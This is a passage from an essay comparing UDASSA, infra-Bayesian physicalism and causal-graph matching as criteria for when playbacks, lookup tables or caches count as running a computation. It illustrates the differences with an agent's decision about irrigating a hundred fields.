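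A causal graph separates the three-bit machine from the counting device. The graph has a point for each bit at each step, and an arrow from one point to another wherever changing the first can change the second. In the three-bit machine, the new x has arrows from y and z, the new y has one from x, and the new z has arrows from x and y. Each step therefore has five arrows, all between different bits. In the counting device, each part affects only its own next value, so the arrows can't match. The rule also has to compare how each part responds to its inputs, because replacing the AND gate with an OR gate would leave every arrow in place.

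Nobody in the discussion considers recordings or lookup tables, but it is easy to work out how the rules would classify them. A working machine matches the computation's causal graph. A playback doesn't, because each lamp has an arrow from the file and none from another lamp. A table of answers doesn't match either, because it has arrows from the input to the output but lacks the points in between. A cache of single steps matches, because changing a bit changes exactly the same later bits as it would in the gates, but a cache that jumps three steps at a time doesn't, because it leaves out the intermediate points.

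The author worries that requiring a part-by-part match would be too strict. In another example, an intelligent program runs enormously slower inside Rule 110, a very simple cellular automaton, and the author feels strongly that any consciousness would survive. But each part of the original program then corresponds to a great many cells and steps, so the rule must allow groups of cells to count as single parts, with some limit on how we choose the groups.

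A commenter suggests measuring the length of the shortest program that translates one computation into the other. This would bring back UDASSA's approach, and it still wouldn't exclude the counting device, because the translation is "apply the rule to the starting state as many times as the counter shows", which is short whenever the rule is short.

The table compares the three rules. Finney gave UDASSA's verdicts on working machines and playbacks, and the rest follow from the definitions.

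| Device | UDASSA | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Same causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working machine | Contributes weight | Run | Match |
| Playback | Contributes about as much, or more | Run, if the recording depends on the outputs | No match |
| Answer table | Contributes if a short program can supply the missing states | Final state only | No match |
| Cached run with a three-step jump | Same as the answer table | Final state only | No match |

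### A choice about a hundred fields

These differences affect what an agent should do. Suppose a program controls the irrigation of a hundred fields. In sixty of them, a controller starts the program afresh every evening and gives it the day's weather report. In the other forty, a cheaper device plays back a recording of the program's deliberation from last Monday, which ended with a signal to open the valves for 60 minutes.

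Tonight's report forecasts light rain, and the program is choosing between 60 minutes and 40. If it chooses 40, all sixty controllers will do the same, because they run the same code on the same report. That saves 20 minutes in each of sixty fields, or 20 hours of pumping. The playbacks will still open their valves for 60 minutes. If the program treated them as instances of itself, it would expect to save 33 hours and 20 minutes. It would then agree to a change that cost as much as 25 hours of pumping, even though the change would save only 20.

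The case is harder if tonight's report is identical to last Monday's. The program always gives the same answer to the same input, so if it answers 40 tonight, it also answered 40 on Monday, and the recording contains 40. Nothing the program does tonight can alter the recording, but the recording's contents depend on how the program answers that report. Someone who considers only physical effects would hold the recording fixed, but would also have to hold the other fifty-nine controllers fixed, since no signal passes between the controllers. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent instead considers what the world would be like if its program gave a different output for this input. In that world, both the other controllers' outputs and the recording would be different.

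If the program remembers Monday, the agent again treats the recording as something it can't change. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the input is the agent's entire history of observations and actions, so tonight's input would include Monday's report and choice. The recording depends on the program's output for the shorter history, and tonight's choice doesn't change that output. This happens even though the theory has no rule against counting recordings.

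UDASSA is less useful for making decisions when the two reports are identical and the program has no memory. The recordings may stay in storage for years, so on Finney's reasoning the program should expect that it is probably in one of them. That expectation may be reasonable, but the program can't use it to work out how many valves will respond to its choice.

The causal graph gives the right number, sixty, because it excludes the playbacks. However, it has no arrows from one controller to another, so it doesn't explain why, when the controller in one field chooses 40, the other fifty-nine do too. To work that out, the program also has to consider what would happen if its code gave a different answer, as agents do in Kosoy and Appel's theory.
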